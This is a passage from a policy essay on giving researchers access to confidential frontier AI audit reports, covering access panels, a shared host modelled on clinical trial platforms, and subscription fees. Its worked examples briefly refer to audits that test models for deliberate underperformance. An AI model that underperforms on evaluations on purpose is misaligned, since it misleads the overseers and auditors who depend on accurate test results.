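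**Appeal.** The developer appeals the panel's decision on the figures to an arbitrator whom both parties to the audit contract named in advance. The arbitrator has two weeks to rule and upholds the decision, and the developer pays the costs because it lost. The team could have appealed on the same terms if the panel had rejected its application or cut the figures. The team publishes 21 weeks after applying and discloses that it read 130 of the report's 142 pages and that the panel removed one name.

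**Penalties.** Nobody on this team breaks the rules, but if a member had photographed a page, the panel could have ended the team's access at once and banned that person from all later reports, and the developer could have sued for its losses. Article 40 may work similarly. An outline of the Irish procedure on Mondaq says that researchers are monitored after they get access and that their access can be withdrawn at any time. The developer should face consequences too. The panel could publish a yearly count of the developer's objections and how many failed, and the audit contract could set a fixed sum that the developer owes if it withholds a report that an approved team is entitled to read.

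### How such a scheme could fail

The example assumes a university that can produce a letter and get its lawyers to read a contract in two weeks. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded from their rejection that an Article 40 request is really an application by an institution, and that researchers should involve data protection, security and legal staff from the start. Bruns lists compliance with formal information-security standards among the requirements. A large university can meet these requirements far more easily than a small nonprofit or an unaffiliated researcher. At the French event that Alliancy covered, an official from France's privacy regulator similarly warned that the best-resourced teams might benefit most from a new EU scheme for health data.

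A reading room reduces this problem, because a university doesn't need certified computers if the report is never stored on them. The panel could also accept individuals sponsored by a recognised institution, and provide a secure remote connection for people who can't afford to travel. The independence rule may be harder to get right. The people who best understand these reports often used to work for a developer or receive free computing credits from one. Excluding them all would leave few expert readers, so the panel should probably exclude only people with a current job or contract at the developer and require others to publish their ties.

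A developer's veto would be worse. X rejected over 95% of requests for public data under a law that required it to give access, so a developer with a free choice would probably reject most requests to read its confidential audits. A right to object to "unsuitable" readers, without listed grounds or a deadline, could also act as a veto, because the developer could delay a request until the report was out of date. But relying on a neutral gatekeeper alone is also risky, since regulators had apparently approved nobody under Article 40 in almost eleven months. An access panel could be faster, because it would deal with a known document, little personal data and a room it already controlled. It would still need a deadline and a rule for what happens if the deadline is missed.

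The scheme would also fail if researchers could read but not publish. Developers might well propose this, since their SOC 2 agreements already work that way. A more limited right to publish would still be useful. Researchers could publish a verdict on the redactions, as METR did for Anthropic's risk reports, though other specialists couldn't fully check the reasons for that verdict.

Even if researchers had a right to publish, peer review would be difficult. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that researchers who obtain sensitive platform data won't be able to share it outside their team, which makes it hard for others to validate the findings. For audit reports, the standard agreement could address this fairly simply by letting a journal send one or two reviewers to the same room, on the same terms, to read the pages the paper relies on.

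## Bundled access to several developers' reports

Bundled access would give a researcher access to several developers' reports through one application and one agreement. A shared host would list the reports and handle requests. Under pre-negotiated access, a researcher who wants to compare developers has to apply to each of them and may get terms that rule out a comparison. No shared host appears to exist for frontier audit reports. The closest precedent is in medicine, where drug companies have shared clinical trial data through common platforms for more than ten years.

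### Why separate access prevents comparison

Suppose a team wants to know which of six developers tests its models most carefully for deliberate underperformance. One developer admits only university staff, so a team member from a nonprofit can't read its report. Another lets the team read everything but publish no figures. The auditors for two other developers define a suspicious run differently, and the auditor for a fifth gives percentages without the number of runs. Each choice may have a good reason, but together they leave the team with perhaps two reports it can compare.

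Frontier auditing already has the conditions for this kind of fragmentation. Brundage and colleagues note that developers typically grant deep access through "bespoke contracts" whose terms outsiders rarely see. Even a single company can give different auditors different terms, which Mother Jones objected to in the case of OpenAI's four auditors.

Separate access also takes a lot of paperwork. If 6 developers each sign with 40 research groups, they need 6 × 40 = 240 agreements. If each developer and each group instead signs once with a common host, they need only 6 + 40 = 46. Adding a seventh developer would then take one more agreement instead of 40. If university lawyers spend two weeks on each agreement, the host would save each group 10 weeks of legal review, or 400 weeks across all 40 groups.

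Most of this reduction in agreements depends on having only one host. If the developers split among several hosts and every group wants to read all the reports, each group has to sign with every host. Two hosts need 86 agreements and three need 126. Six hosts, one for each developer, need 246, which is slightly more than with no host.

The arithmetic counts only signatures and leaves out decisions about individual requests. If every developer insists on reviewing every request, 40 groups still require 240 reviews. The developers also have to agree on the common text before anyone can sign it, which could take longer than any single negotiation.

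### How a shared host would work

The developer and its auditor would sign a deposit agreement with the host before the audit starts. When the audit ends, the auditor would send the host the full report, with the most sensitive material in separate annexes, and later any corrections. The auditor would also fill in a cover sheet with fixed fields, such as the model version, the safeguards in place, the number of attempts and the rule for scoring a run. Researchers need the cover sheet to see which results they can reasonably compare, because auditors will keep using different methods.

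Every reader would sign the same agreement, which should include an explicit right to compare developers by name, because data agreements sometimes restrict what researchers may combine. For example, in *Neoadjuvant–adjuvant pertuzumab in HER2-positive early breast cancer*, a drug trial report, Roche tells researchers not to link individual patients' anonymised records across outside sources. Roche's reason is presumably privacy, which hardly applies to audit reports, but a developer's lawyers might propose a similar clause to prevent an unflattering ranking.

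One panel would approve readers, following the steps described for pre-negotiated access. A group approved in March to read two reports could ask for a third in June with a short addition to its project plan. Applying need not take long. *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis* reports that its team took 30 to 60 minutes to submit a request on one of the medical platforms, with a protocol and other documents already prepared.

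The host would also publish a catalogue of the reports. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions they depend on and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. If the catalogue showed which findings had lapsed, researchers would be less likely to compare a current audit with a lapsed one. The catalogue should also list audits that a developer has announced but not deposited, so that readers know what is missing.

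The reports wouldn't all need the same security. According to *Health Data Sharing Platforms*, the medical platform Vivli offers some data for download and restricts other data to a secure online environment. An audit host could similarly let approved readers download a report on whether a company followed its procedures, but let them view a report only in a reading room if it contains working cyberattacks.

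### What happened when drug companies shared trial data

The company or funder responsible for a drug trial, called its sponsor, usually publishes averages but not individual patients' records. Other researchers want these records, with identifying details removed, to check the original analysis or combine several trials.

Three platforms handle many requests for clinical trial data. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR) began taking proposals in 2013 and opened to several sponsors in 2014. It advertises itself as a "one-stop shop" where researchers can combine different sponsors' data in one secure workspace. Vivli, an independent nonprofit, launched in 2018. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project also reviews requests, but Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* lists only two current partners, Johnson & Johnson and its former consumer health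 business, Kenvue. YODA is therefore an example of a university acting as gatekeeper, but it provides little evidence about whether rival companies will share a host.

The table draws on Vivli (2026), CSDR's *Metrics* (2024) and, for YODA's requests and publications, Johnson & Johnson's *Ten years of YODA* (2024).

| | Vivli | CSDR | YODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of figures | 1 October 2026 | About 1 April 2024 | November 2024 |
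| Companies and funders | 59 | 17 | 2 |
| Trials listed | 8,711 | 3,072 | Over 500 |
| Requests submitted | 2,233 | 757 | Not given |
| Approved | 1,054 | 484 | 433 |
| Refused | 281 | 91, including some told to resubmit | Not given |
| Publications | 646 | 129 | 154 |

Reviewers approved most of the requests they decided on. The approval rate for these was about 79% at Vivli and 84% at CSDR. But a smaller share of all applications succeeded. Vivli approved 47% of the requests it had received, some of which were still in progress, and 51% of CSDR's proposals led to a signed agreement.

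More researchers dropped out than were turned down. At Vivli, researchers withdrew 865 requests, about three times as many as Vivli refused. At CSDR, 218 proposals ended before the data was ready because the researchers withdrew or stopped replying, while 117 failed the initial checks or the panel's review. The figures don't include the researchers' reasons. Some may have lost their funding or found other data, but others probably gave up because of the delay or the paperwork. If an audit host reported only its approval rate, readers wouldn't know how many researchers had dropped out.

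For proposals submitted in 2021, CSDR reports a median wait of five months from submission to access, based on only four cases. The initial checks took two months on average, twice as long as the panel's review. CSDR says that researchers can greatly shorten the legal stage by accepting the standard agreement. Roche tells researchers that access through Vivli takes a few months on average and that the time depends partly on how many companies' data they request. A bundled request can therefore be slower than a single one if every company has to process it.

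For *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022) randomly selected 62 of the main trials behind recent European drug approvals and asked the sponsors for the data. They received it for ten trials, after a median of 253 days, and only four of the ten came through shared platforms. Of the 52 trials whose data they did not receive, 40 belonged to companies with a data-sharing policy. In another project, the team selected 62 trials from those listed on the three platforms and got agreement to share data for 90% of them.

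The contrast suggests that what a company deposits matters more than how strict the panel is. A host for audit reports would do little good if developers could decide after each audit whether to deposit the report, since they would probably withhold the ones researchers need most. The deposit agreement should therefore cover every audit of a given kind, whatever the auditor finds.

Researchers have also used the platforms' data less to check trials than to do new research. Siebert and colleagues found that only three of 88 published outputs from the data were re-analyses of the original trial. They cite a survey in which 97% of trial researchers were willing to share data for combining with other trials, but only 73% were willing to share it for a re-analysis. Independent researchers would often want audit reports for this kind of checking. Depositors may have less to fear from it than they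 think, because Siebert and colleagues reproduced the original conclusions of all ten trials they could check.

Demand for true bundles was modest too. Of the 735 proposals CSDR received from January 2014, 135 (18%) asked for data from more than one sponsor. Frontier audits may attract a larger share of comparative projects, because there are only a few developers and they build similar products, but this guess is too uncertain for a host to base its budget on.

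### Did rival hosts recreate the fragmentation?

*EFSPI/PSI working group on data sharing*, a 2016 guide for academics, said that combining clinical trial data on different companies' products was "still not a reality" because the data-sharing platforms differed. It expressed hope that this would change, since most of the platforms used the same software. *Ethics approval in applications for open-access clinical trial data* (So and Knoppers, 2017) found that platforms still had different rules on whether applicants needed approval from an ethics committee.

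*Sharing individual participant data* (Rydzewska, Stewart and Tierney, 2022) explains that the trials relevant to one question may be on several platforms, some of which allow analysis only inside their own secure workspace. Even if researchers who want to combine the trials can download data from one platform, its agreement will probably forbid them to upload the data to another. They then have to summarise each platform's trials separately and combine the summaries, which rules out some more detailed analyses.

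Readers of audit reports would have a milder version of this problem. They could read one report in London and another in Boston, then compare their checked notes. But to rescore both auditors' transcripts by the same rule, they would need both sets of transcripts in one place, or permission to run the same program in both places.

Roche and Bayer shared data through CSDR in 2017, but both now direct researchers to Vivli. This probably makes access easier, because more companies use the same site. But companies on the same site can still apply different rules. Vivli's *Reasons for Denial* (2026) lists requests refused because they fell outside one contributor's own policy. In *Safety and tolerability of long-term treatment with darolutamide*, Bayer promises to take no part in the review panel's decisions. Pfizer, by contrast, refused a Vivli request from Siebert and colleagues for insufficient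 scientific merit, although other sponsors shared data for the same project.

Companies on the same platform can differ widely in how often they respond positively to researchers. On CSDR, researchers could ask about trials that the site didn't list. By September 2022, GSK had given a positive answer for 216 of 303 such trials, and Eisai for 6 of 67, though the two companies may have received requests for different kinds of trials.

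Competition between hosts is another risk. The workshop paper *An agenda-setting paper on data sharing platforms* describes health platforms that compete for deposits and may duplicate each other's work. In frontier auditing, developers would choose where to deposit their reports, so rival hosts might compete by offering them more control over who can read the reports. With only a handful of large developers, a second host would add too little benefit to justify this risk.

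### The economics of bundling

If a host charges for access, bundling may also increase the number of reports that people read. In *Bundling Information Goods* (1999), Bakos and Brynjolfsson analyse why sellers of digital goods often profit more by selling a collection at one price. They credit the economist George Stigler (1963) with the original insight that selling two goods as a bundle can be more profitable if the buyers who value one highly place little value on the other.

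Suppose two research groups are choosing between two reports, A and B, and an extra copy costs the host nothing. Group 1 studies cyberattacks and values report A at 9 and report B at 1. Group 2 studies biosecurity and values A at 1 and B at 9. If the host charges 9 per report, each group buys one and the host earns 18. If it charges 1 per report, both groups buy both, but it earns only 4. If it sells the two reports together for 10, both groups buy the bundle, since each values the pair at 10. The host then earns 20, and both groups read both reports.

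The host gains from bundling only because the two groups value the reports differently. If both groups valued each report at 5, both would buy both reports at that price, and the host would earn 20, the same as from a bundle priced at 10.

Bundling can reduce readership. In an example from Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 90% of people value any one good at 10 and the rest value it at 1. The seller does best to charge 10 for each good, which 90% of people pay. The best price for a bundle of two such goods is 20, but only 81% of people value both highly enough to pay that. A host should be wary of bundling if nearly every group wants each report.

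The result is stronger when the bundle contains many goods. A buyer who has little interest in some reports will probably value others highly, so buyers differ less in how much they value a large collection than in how much they value a single report. The seller can then set one price that nearly everyone will pay. But this doesn't work if the same factor raises or lowers a buyer's valuation of everything. A well-funded institute may be willing to pay more than a small nonprofit for every report, and bundling doesn't reduce that difference. In that case, Bakos and Brynjolfsson propose charging different kinds of buyers different prices.

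Another condition that matters for audit reports is that extra copies must cost very little. Sending a file is nearly free, but supervising a reader for four days and checking their notes is not. The host could avoid this problem by including only permission to read in the bundle and rationing time in the reading room separately.

The other condition concerns who benefits. In the example with different tastes, each group pays 10 for reports it values at 10, so the host takes the whole gain. Bakos and Brynjolfsson show that, under their assumptions, the buyers' share per good shrinks towards zero as the bundle grows. A profit-seeking host could therefore widen readership while leaving researchers hardly better off. A nonprofit could charge 6 for the same bundle if that covered its costs.

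A team that compares developers may get little value from report A without report B. Bakos and Brynjolfsson call such goods complements and note that they give sellers an additional reason to bundle. This reason holds even if every group has the same tastes.

### How a shared host could fail

The common terms could end up as strict as the most cautious developer's. If five developers would let researchers publish figures and a sixth refuses, a host that needs unanimous consent has to adopt the sixth developer's rule. Vivli lets contributors keep their own policies, which makes it easier for them to join but leaves researchers with different rules for each company.

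A better compromise would be to set the same terms for every developer on eligibility, deadlines and the right to publish, but let developers choose stricter security for listed annexes. A developer that rejects the shared terms would stay out, and the catalogue would mark it as absent. Researchers would gain more from access to four developers' reports with the right to publish than from access to six developers' reports without it.

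A shared store is also a more attractive target for thieves. One breach could expose every depositor's training methods, along with working attacks on several companies' models. Rydzewska and colleagues note that CSDR and YODA normally arrange access to data rather than hold it. An audit host could likewise leave the reports with the auditors, copy the ones a project needs into a reading room, and delete the copies afterwards.

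Another safeguard is to send the analysis to the data. Rydzewska and colleagues describe DataSHIELD, software that lets researchers query records remotely without holding them. In an audit version, the researchers would write a scoring rule, and each auditor would run it on its own transcripts and share only the totals. But the researchers couldn't inspect the transcripts themselves, so if they suspected that an auditor had mislabelled its transcripts, they would have to rely on that same auditor to check.

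A single host also becomes the sole gatekeeper. If six developers decide separately, a group rejected by one can still read the other five reports, but a single mistake or prejudice on a common panel shuts it out of all six. Rival hosts may struggle to compete, since Bakos and Brynjolfsson argue that bundling can lead to winner-take-all markets. Researchers need to be able to appeal to someone outside the host. The host should also publish its refusals with reasons, as Vivli does, and the deposit agreement should leave developers and auditors free to share a report directly.

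Finally, bundled access might help rivals learn from each other. According to CNA, AI companies already worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors, and someone who had read six developers' reports would know more than most evaluators. Such conflicts seem to have been rare in medicine, where CSDR lists a potential conflict of interest or competitive risk for only two of its 757 proposals. But drug companies can rely on patents and often share a trial's data only after regulators have approved the drug, whereas AI developers depend more on secrecy and would be sharing reports on current models.

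Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. The host could ask the same of anyone who reads an annex on training methods. It probably shouldn't ask this of people who read only the main text, because a long ban on industry jobs would put off many young researchers. Developers should have no seat on the panel and no access to each other's reports, partly because competitors in the United States and the EU can break competition law by exchanging commercially sensitive information, even through an intermediary. For the same reason, the host should keep each developer's objections confidential from the others.

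### Who could run it

| Possible host | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An auditors' association | Its members understand the reports and already hold many of them | It would decide whether to admit critics of its own members |
| A public institute | It can have secure premises, public funding and legal powers | A change of government could alter its priorities, and foreign developers may not trust it |
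| A university | It has experience with independent research and peer review | It may depend on industry money and lack strong security |

An auditors' association would be the quickest to start. The AI Evaluator Forum already publishes a standard on auditors' working conditions, and it could add a common cover sheet. But its members would have an interest in turning away researchers who wanted to show that the members' audits were poor. The developers they audit also hire them or grant them access. An association is therefore better suited to writing the reporting format than to deciding who can read the reports.

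A public institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, would be the safest place to keep dangerous material. It would be less suited to deciding who gets access, because governments want good relations with the companies and may wish to keep some findings quiet for political reasons. Developers might also fear that anything they deposited would reach a regulator or be requested under freedom of information law.

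Brundage and colleagues propose a different public-interest body, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". Its standards would need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could therefore require auditors to deposit their reports as a condition of accreditation, a power that no association or university has. But it would be a poor choice for deciding who may read the reports, because research that exposed a careless auditor would also embarrass the body that accredited it.

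Researchers would probably find a university the most credible host. Yale's YODA Project has reviewed requests for Johnson & Johnson's data since 2014, so the arrangement can last. It also shows why it is useful to let researchers ask about material that isn't in the catalogue. By August 2018, they had made 161 such inquiries about more than 200 trials, and Johnson & Johnson could make 124 of them available, according to *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*. A university that trains AI models with a developer's money or computing credits would have to disclose this, and preferably let people outside the university decide on access requests.

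The host and the panel can be separate. In *Fenebrutinib in H1 antihistamine-refractory chronic spontaneous urticaria*, Roche explains that researchers request its data through Vivli, but a panel managed by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, decides whether to grant access. For audit reports, a university or a new nonprofit could run the catalogue and the agreements, a panel from several other institutions could approve readers, and a public institute could hold the few annexes that need government-grade security. This would take more coordination than using one organisation, but no single body would control both the reports and the choice of readers.

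A host could build the catalogue first, because developers would not have to deposit confidential reports for it. The host could start with the Belfer Center team's collection of published evaluation reports and ask developers to add the date, auditor and subject of each audit they have kept private.

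## Subscription access to continuing audits

With subscription access, a researcher receives an audit report and all updates, corrections and withdrawal notices issued during an agreed period. The subscription may be free or paid, and it may cover one developer's reports or all the reports held by a shared host. No frontier auditor appears to offer researchers such a subscription yet. Subscriptions would be useful because audit conclusions go out of date quickly, but the updates need funding.

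### How an audit conclusion expires

After release, developers keep retraining their models, adjusting the safety filters or changing how several copies work together in one product, sometimes without giving outside evaluators early access. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

The paper proposes "live certification", in which an audit's conclusions lapse when their stated conditions no longer hold. Those conditions could include the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model. The report should also say what kinds of change would require a new evaluation. When such a change happens, the auditor flags or downgrades the conclusion until it has reviewed the change. Fixed expiry dates would be simpler to run, but a conclusion could become false well before its date or remain sound long after it.

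An audit report's chapter on governance could still be current when its chapter on cyberattacks is out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-moving subjects such as governance and safety culture every six or twelve months, conducting a new review after each major release or serious incident, and continuously monitoring the model's behavior through its API with automated tools.

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule that would limit each finding to one version and a defined set of uses, and have an auditor reassess it whenever the developer deploys an updated version. For a model that changes every few weeks, this could mean almost constant auditing or long periods with no valid findings. The looser rule is also hard to apply because, as Brundage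 and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has agreed how large a change must be before it counts. Two auditors could treat the same update differently, and a researcher comparing their reports would need to know that.

Outsiders can detect some changes to a model without relying on the developer to announce them. A tool called stampr-AI checks a model's "fingerprint" through its API. But outsiders can't tell from a changed fingerprint which of the auditor's conclusions still hold.

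### What a subscriber would receive

Suppose an auditor reports in March that a model gives novices little help with cyberattacks when its safety filter is on. In April the developer loosens the filter. Within a week, subscribers receive a notice that the conclusion about cyberattacks is under review and that the rest of the report still holds. The auditor retests the model in June, finds that the filter now stops fewer attacks, and issues a weaker conclusion. In August the developer retires the model and the conclusion lapses. A researcher who read the report only in March might still be citing the original conclusion in the autumn.

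To avoid this, a subscription should include:

- new full reports
- updates, with the changed passages marked and the reasons for each change
- notices of conclusions that the auditor has flagged, downgraded or withdrawn
- a record of which model version each conclusion covered, and for which dates.

The record of versions may be the most useful item. With a complete record, a researcher could count the withdrawn conclusions and measure how long each mistaken one had stood. If an auditor overwrote its old reports, nobody could check how often its conclusions had failed.

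Researchers would pass the eligibility check once, and the host could ask them each year whether their jobs or funding had changed. The host could email them notices of updates, because a notice like "chapter 4 has changed" reveals nothing confidential. The new chapter would stay in the reading room.

### A worked fee

Suppose, for illustration, that preparing and hosting the researchers' versions costs $300,000 a year, regardless of how many people read them, and each subscribing group adds $2,000 for checks and support. To break even with *n* groups, the host has to charge each one $300,000 / *n* + $2,000.

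With 50 groups, the fee is $6,000 + $2,000 = $8,000. If half of them leave, the other 25 split the same fixed cost, and the fee rises to $12,000 + $2,000 = $14,000. If the increase drives out ten more, the remaining 15 pay $22,000 each.

Each subscriber that leaves raises the price for the rest, which may cause more to leave. Those that stay will tend to be the richest groups, not necessarily the ones with the most to contribute. Equal fees are also wasteful. A small nonprofit that can afford $3,000 would cover the $2,000 cost of serving it and contribute $1,000 towards the fixed cost, so the other subscribers are worse off if the price keeps it out.

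### What happened when X began charging researchers

Twitter, now X, used to let researchers collect posts through its API for free. One tool gave them about 10 million posts a month, according to The Japan Times (2023). In February 2023, the company told researchers that free access would end. They then had to pay $100 a month for 10,000 posts, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) says academics used to get a million posts a month for free. After the change, a million posts cost $5,000.

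The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for access to platform data, objected in an open letter in April (Common Dreams, 2023). It wrote that even the most expensive package would provide 80% less data than an earlier low-cost feed, at about 400 times the price. Researchers had told the coalition that the change put more than 250 projects at risk. Later that year, it surveyed 167 affected researchers and counted more than 100 projects that they had cancelled, halted or moved to other platforms. One loss was Botometer, an Indiana University tool that detected automated accounts and that Musk himself had cited.

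These numbers don't measure what share of research on X ended, because the coalition surveyed people affected by the change. Price also wasn't the only deterrent, since about half of the respondents were increasingly worried about legal trouble after X sued a nonprofit that documents hate speech. But the survey is decent evidence that a new charge can stop ongoing work, including work that many other people use.

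One of the survey's authors told Columbia Journalism Review that researchers who bought a small package got too few posts to generalise from. An audit subscription that sold data in portions would have the same flaw. If 9 of an auditor's 600 test runs showed deliberate underperformance, a team that could afford only 60 randomly chosen runs would expect to find about one.

Many respondents planned to switch from Twitter to Reddit, but *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) notes that Reddit also restricted free access after Twitter did. Researchers who can't afford one developer's audits might similarly switch to studying a developer whose audits cost less. The most expensive reports would then get the least scrutiny, however risky the models were.

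X also threatened to sue researchers who didn't delete the posts they had already collected, according to *Social Media Bot Detection Research*. An audit subscription agreement should therefore let researchers who stop paying keep any notes that staff have cleared and publish work based on them. It should also limit price rises. The host should set the fee, because a developer could use it to discourage research on itself, as X did.

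### Who could not afford university journals

For decades, the price of academic journal subscriptions rose faster than many university library budgets. In 2012 a faculty council at Harvard, one of the richest universities, said journals from large publishers were costing it about $3.75 million a year and called this unsustainable. The University of California ended its contract with Elsevier, one of the largest publishers, in 2019 and didn't reach a new one until 2021.

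Universities of that size can bargain, and their libraries can borrow articles from each other. The prices were harder on small colleges, charities, researchers in poorer countries and people with no institution. A high fee for audit reports would keep out roughly the same groups, and they would have fewer ways around it. A scholar can often get an article by emailing its author, but an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement couldn't share a report that way.

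Publishers have offered free or cheap journals to institutions in lower-income countries since 2002, through a programme now called Research4Life. It has helped many researchers, but the publishers can withdraw access. In January 2011 several of them removed more than 2,000 journals from the programme in Bangladesh, and restored access only after protests. Waivers based on a country's income also miss poor institutions in rich countries.

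Many readers without a journal subscription turned to Sci-Hub, a website that distributes pirated articles. Piracy costs a journal publisher money, but a leaked audit report might also help an attacker. High fees could therefore weaken security a little, since they would give more people a reason to look for an unauthorised copy.

### Ways to keep the fee down

The table applies five ways of paying to the same illustrative host, which has 50 subscribing groups and costs $400,000 a year in total.

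| Method | What readers pay | What others pay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fees | $8,000 each | Nothing | Small groups leave and the fee rises |
| Public funding of the fixed cost | $2,000 each | $300,000 from the government | A new government may cut it |
| Levy on six developers | Nothing | About $66,700 from each developer | It needs a law, or developers can stop paying |
| Fees by ability to pay | $20,000 from 10 groups, $8,000 from 20 and $2,000 from 20 | Nothing | Someone has to judge what each group can afford |
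| Waivers for 20 groups | About $13,300 from each of the other 30 | Nothing | Some of those 30 may leave |

A levy would cost developers very little, since $66,700 is about 0.013% of a year's revenue even for a company at the Illinois audit rule's $500 million threshold. Kalkar and colleagues argue that companies should pay for audits because they create the risks and profit from the products. Their proposed law would make companies pay in advance into a pooled fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the auditors. As American precedents, they cite the fees that public companies pay to support the regulator of their auditors and the fees that drug companies pay to fund official review of their clinical trials.

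Their fund would also pay for publishing aggregate findings, and it could easily cover versions of the full reports for researchers. Administrators would have to protect that part of the budget, because if money ran short, they would probably pay for another audit before paying for outsiders to read the previous one.

Voluntary contributions are riskier. Meta put $130 million into a trust to fund six years of its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta can't take the money back, but the board still depends on the company for further funding. A developer that paid for researchers' access year by year could stop after the first critical paper. If no law compels developers to pay, they should at least pay several years ahead.

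Public and industry funding can be combined. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers, and committees independent of these sponsors evaluate the research. Fees based on ability to pay also have a precedent in the International Accord, an agreement on textile factory safety under which clothing brands pay on a sliding scale.

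Waivers alone move the cost to other readers, so they work much better alongside a levy. If six developers paid $50,000 each, they would cover the fixed cost, and waiving the $2,000 fee for 20 groups would leave only $40,000 unfunded.

### Could readers' fees make auditors more independent?

An auditor that earned money from readers might need less money from developers. Brundage and colleagues report that AI assessment organisations are generally funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. They warn that auditors who compete for a developer's contracts may come to favour conclusions the developer likes, even unconsciously. Their appendix on funding lists insurers, pools run by regulators, business customers in high-stakes sectors, and industry-wide levies as other possible sources of money. They single out insurers and regulators because both want an accurate picture of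 the risk, but they say there is too little evidence to recommend any one model.

They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) still listed evaluator funding among the unanswered questions.

The best-known nonprofit auditors already do much of this work without taking developers' money. METR is funded by donations, and its *Featured Research* page says that it accepts no compensation for assessing risks from frontier models. It does accept access and tokens (units of model use). Transluce is also unpaid for its pilot, but OpenAI will give it free computing, devices and a temporary workspace. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI gets its money from foundations, individuals and companies, including an AI insurance business, and that no donor provides most of it.

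Researchers' fees would be small next to these organisations' budgets. In the worked example, the $8,000 fee leaves no surplus. Doubling the fee to $16,000 without losing any subscribers, which is very optimistic, would give the host $400,000 a year to pass on. AVERI, which is more of a think tank than an auditor, was aiming to raise $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The surplus would be about 3% of that.

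Subscription fees wouldn't do much for a commercial auditor's independence either. Brundage and colleagues mention that other professions often see a threat to independence when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from each of three developers. To bring each developer's share down to 15%, it needs total revenue of about $6.7 million, so it has to find another $3.7 million elsewhere. The same optimistic surplus would cover roughly a ninth of that. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors may need a higher threshold because there are so few frontier developers.

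Insurers and large business customers could pay much more than researchers. But auditors would still be under pressure to stay on good terms with a developer that controls access to the next model. If the developer shut an auditor out, the auditor would have nothing new to send its subscribers, however many it had.

### What credit ratings suggest

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. They used to sell their ratings to investors, then switched to charging the companies that issue the bonds. Moody's made the change in 1970 and S&P in 1974, so researchers can compare the two agencies during the years when only Moody's charged issuers.

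*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, and it occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. This suggests that the payments influenced the ratings.

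Higher ratings weren't necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switch and finds that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. The paper proposes that a contract with the issuer gives the agency better private information. Both findings could be true if the agencies became more generous on average but also better at telling strong companies from weak ones.

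More recent evidence doesn't clearly favour either model. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three agencies that charge issuers with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. S&P's ratings were more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were similar or worse. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer sudden large downgrades, but it also reversed itself more often. Because the comparison included only one investor-paid agency, some of these differences may reflect the firm itself rather than who pays it. Still, frequent updates and reversals are what one might expect if subscribers pay for news, and an audit subscription might likewise encourage frequent updates, some of them premature.

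Paying readers can also create bias. In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sanctioned Egan-Jones for falsely stating that it didn't know whether its subscribers stood to gain or lose from particular securities. Its founder and main analyst had learned a client's position on at least three occasions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which business students, acting as rating analysts, gave a company a higher rating if an important client had bet on its success and a lower one if the client had bet against it. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated.

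Students in an experiment may behave differently from professional analysts, but the risk seems real for audits too. An insurer might prefer an alarming report that justified higher premiums, and an investor in a rival developer might want one even more. The host could reduce this risk by keeping subscribers' names from the auditor and limiting the share of income that comes from any one subscriber. A wide group of expert readers would probably also help, since they could spot a slanted conclusion.

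Auditors would still need supervision if someone else paid them. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) attributes the credit rating agencies' failures before the 2008 financial crisis largely to weak oversight. Regulators had guaranteed the agencies business by requiring certain ratings for what banks could buy, but did little to check the agencies themselves. Illinois will similarly guarantee auditors' business from 2028.

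### Why paying readers could mean fewer readers

When investors paid for credit ratings, only subscribers could see them. Agencies began releasing ratings free to the public only after issuers started paying, according to *Credit Ratings* (2024). Charging readers for audit reports could therefore leave the public with access to fewer of them, even if it made auditors somewhat more independent.

The more an auditor puts in its free public summary, the less a subscription is worth. In the worked example, suppose the auditor adds its scoring rules and error rates to the summary, and 20 of the 50 groups decide that this is enough. The fee for the other 30 then rises from $8,000 to $12,000. An auditor that depended on the income might write a vaguer summary next time, delay publication, or oppose a law that required it to publish more.

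An auditor normally has a reason to push for publication, because its reputation depends on people seeing its work, while the developer often wants to keep details private. Once the auditor sells those details to subscribers, both gain from a thin public summary, and nobody in the negotiation represents the public. Illinois's rule that developers must publish the redacted report helps protect against this, because an auditor couldn't sell material that its client had to publish.

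An independent host could also collect the fees and pay the auditor a fixed amount for preparing the researchers' versions, however many people subscribed. Subscriptions would then give the auditor no reason to hide its findings from non-subscribers. The auditor wouldn't gain much financial independence, since its income would no longer grow with the number of subscribers, but the arrangement is still worthwhile because researchers' fees could contribute little to an auditor's budget anyway.

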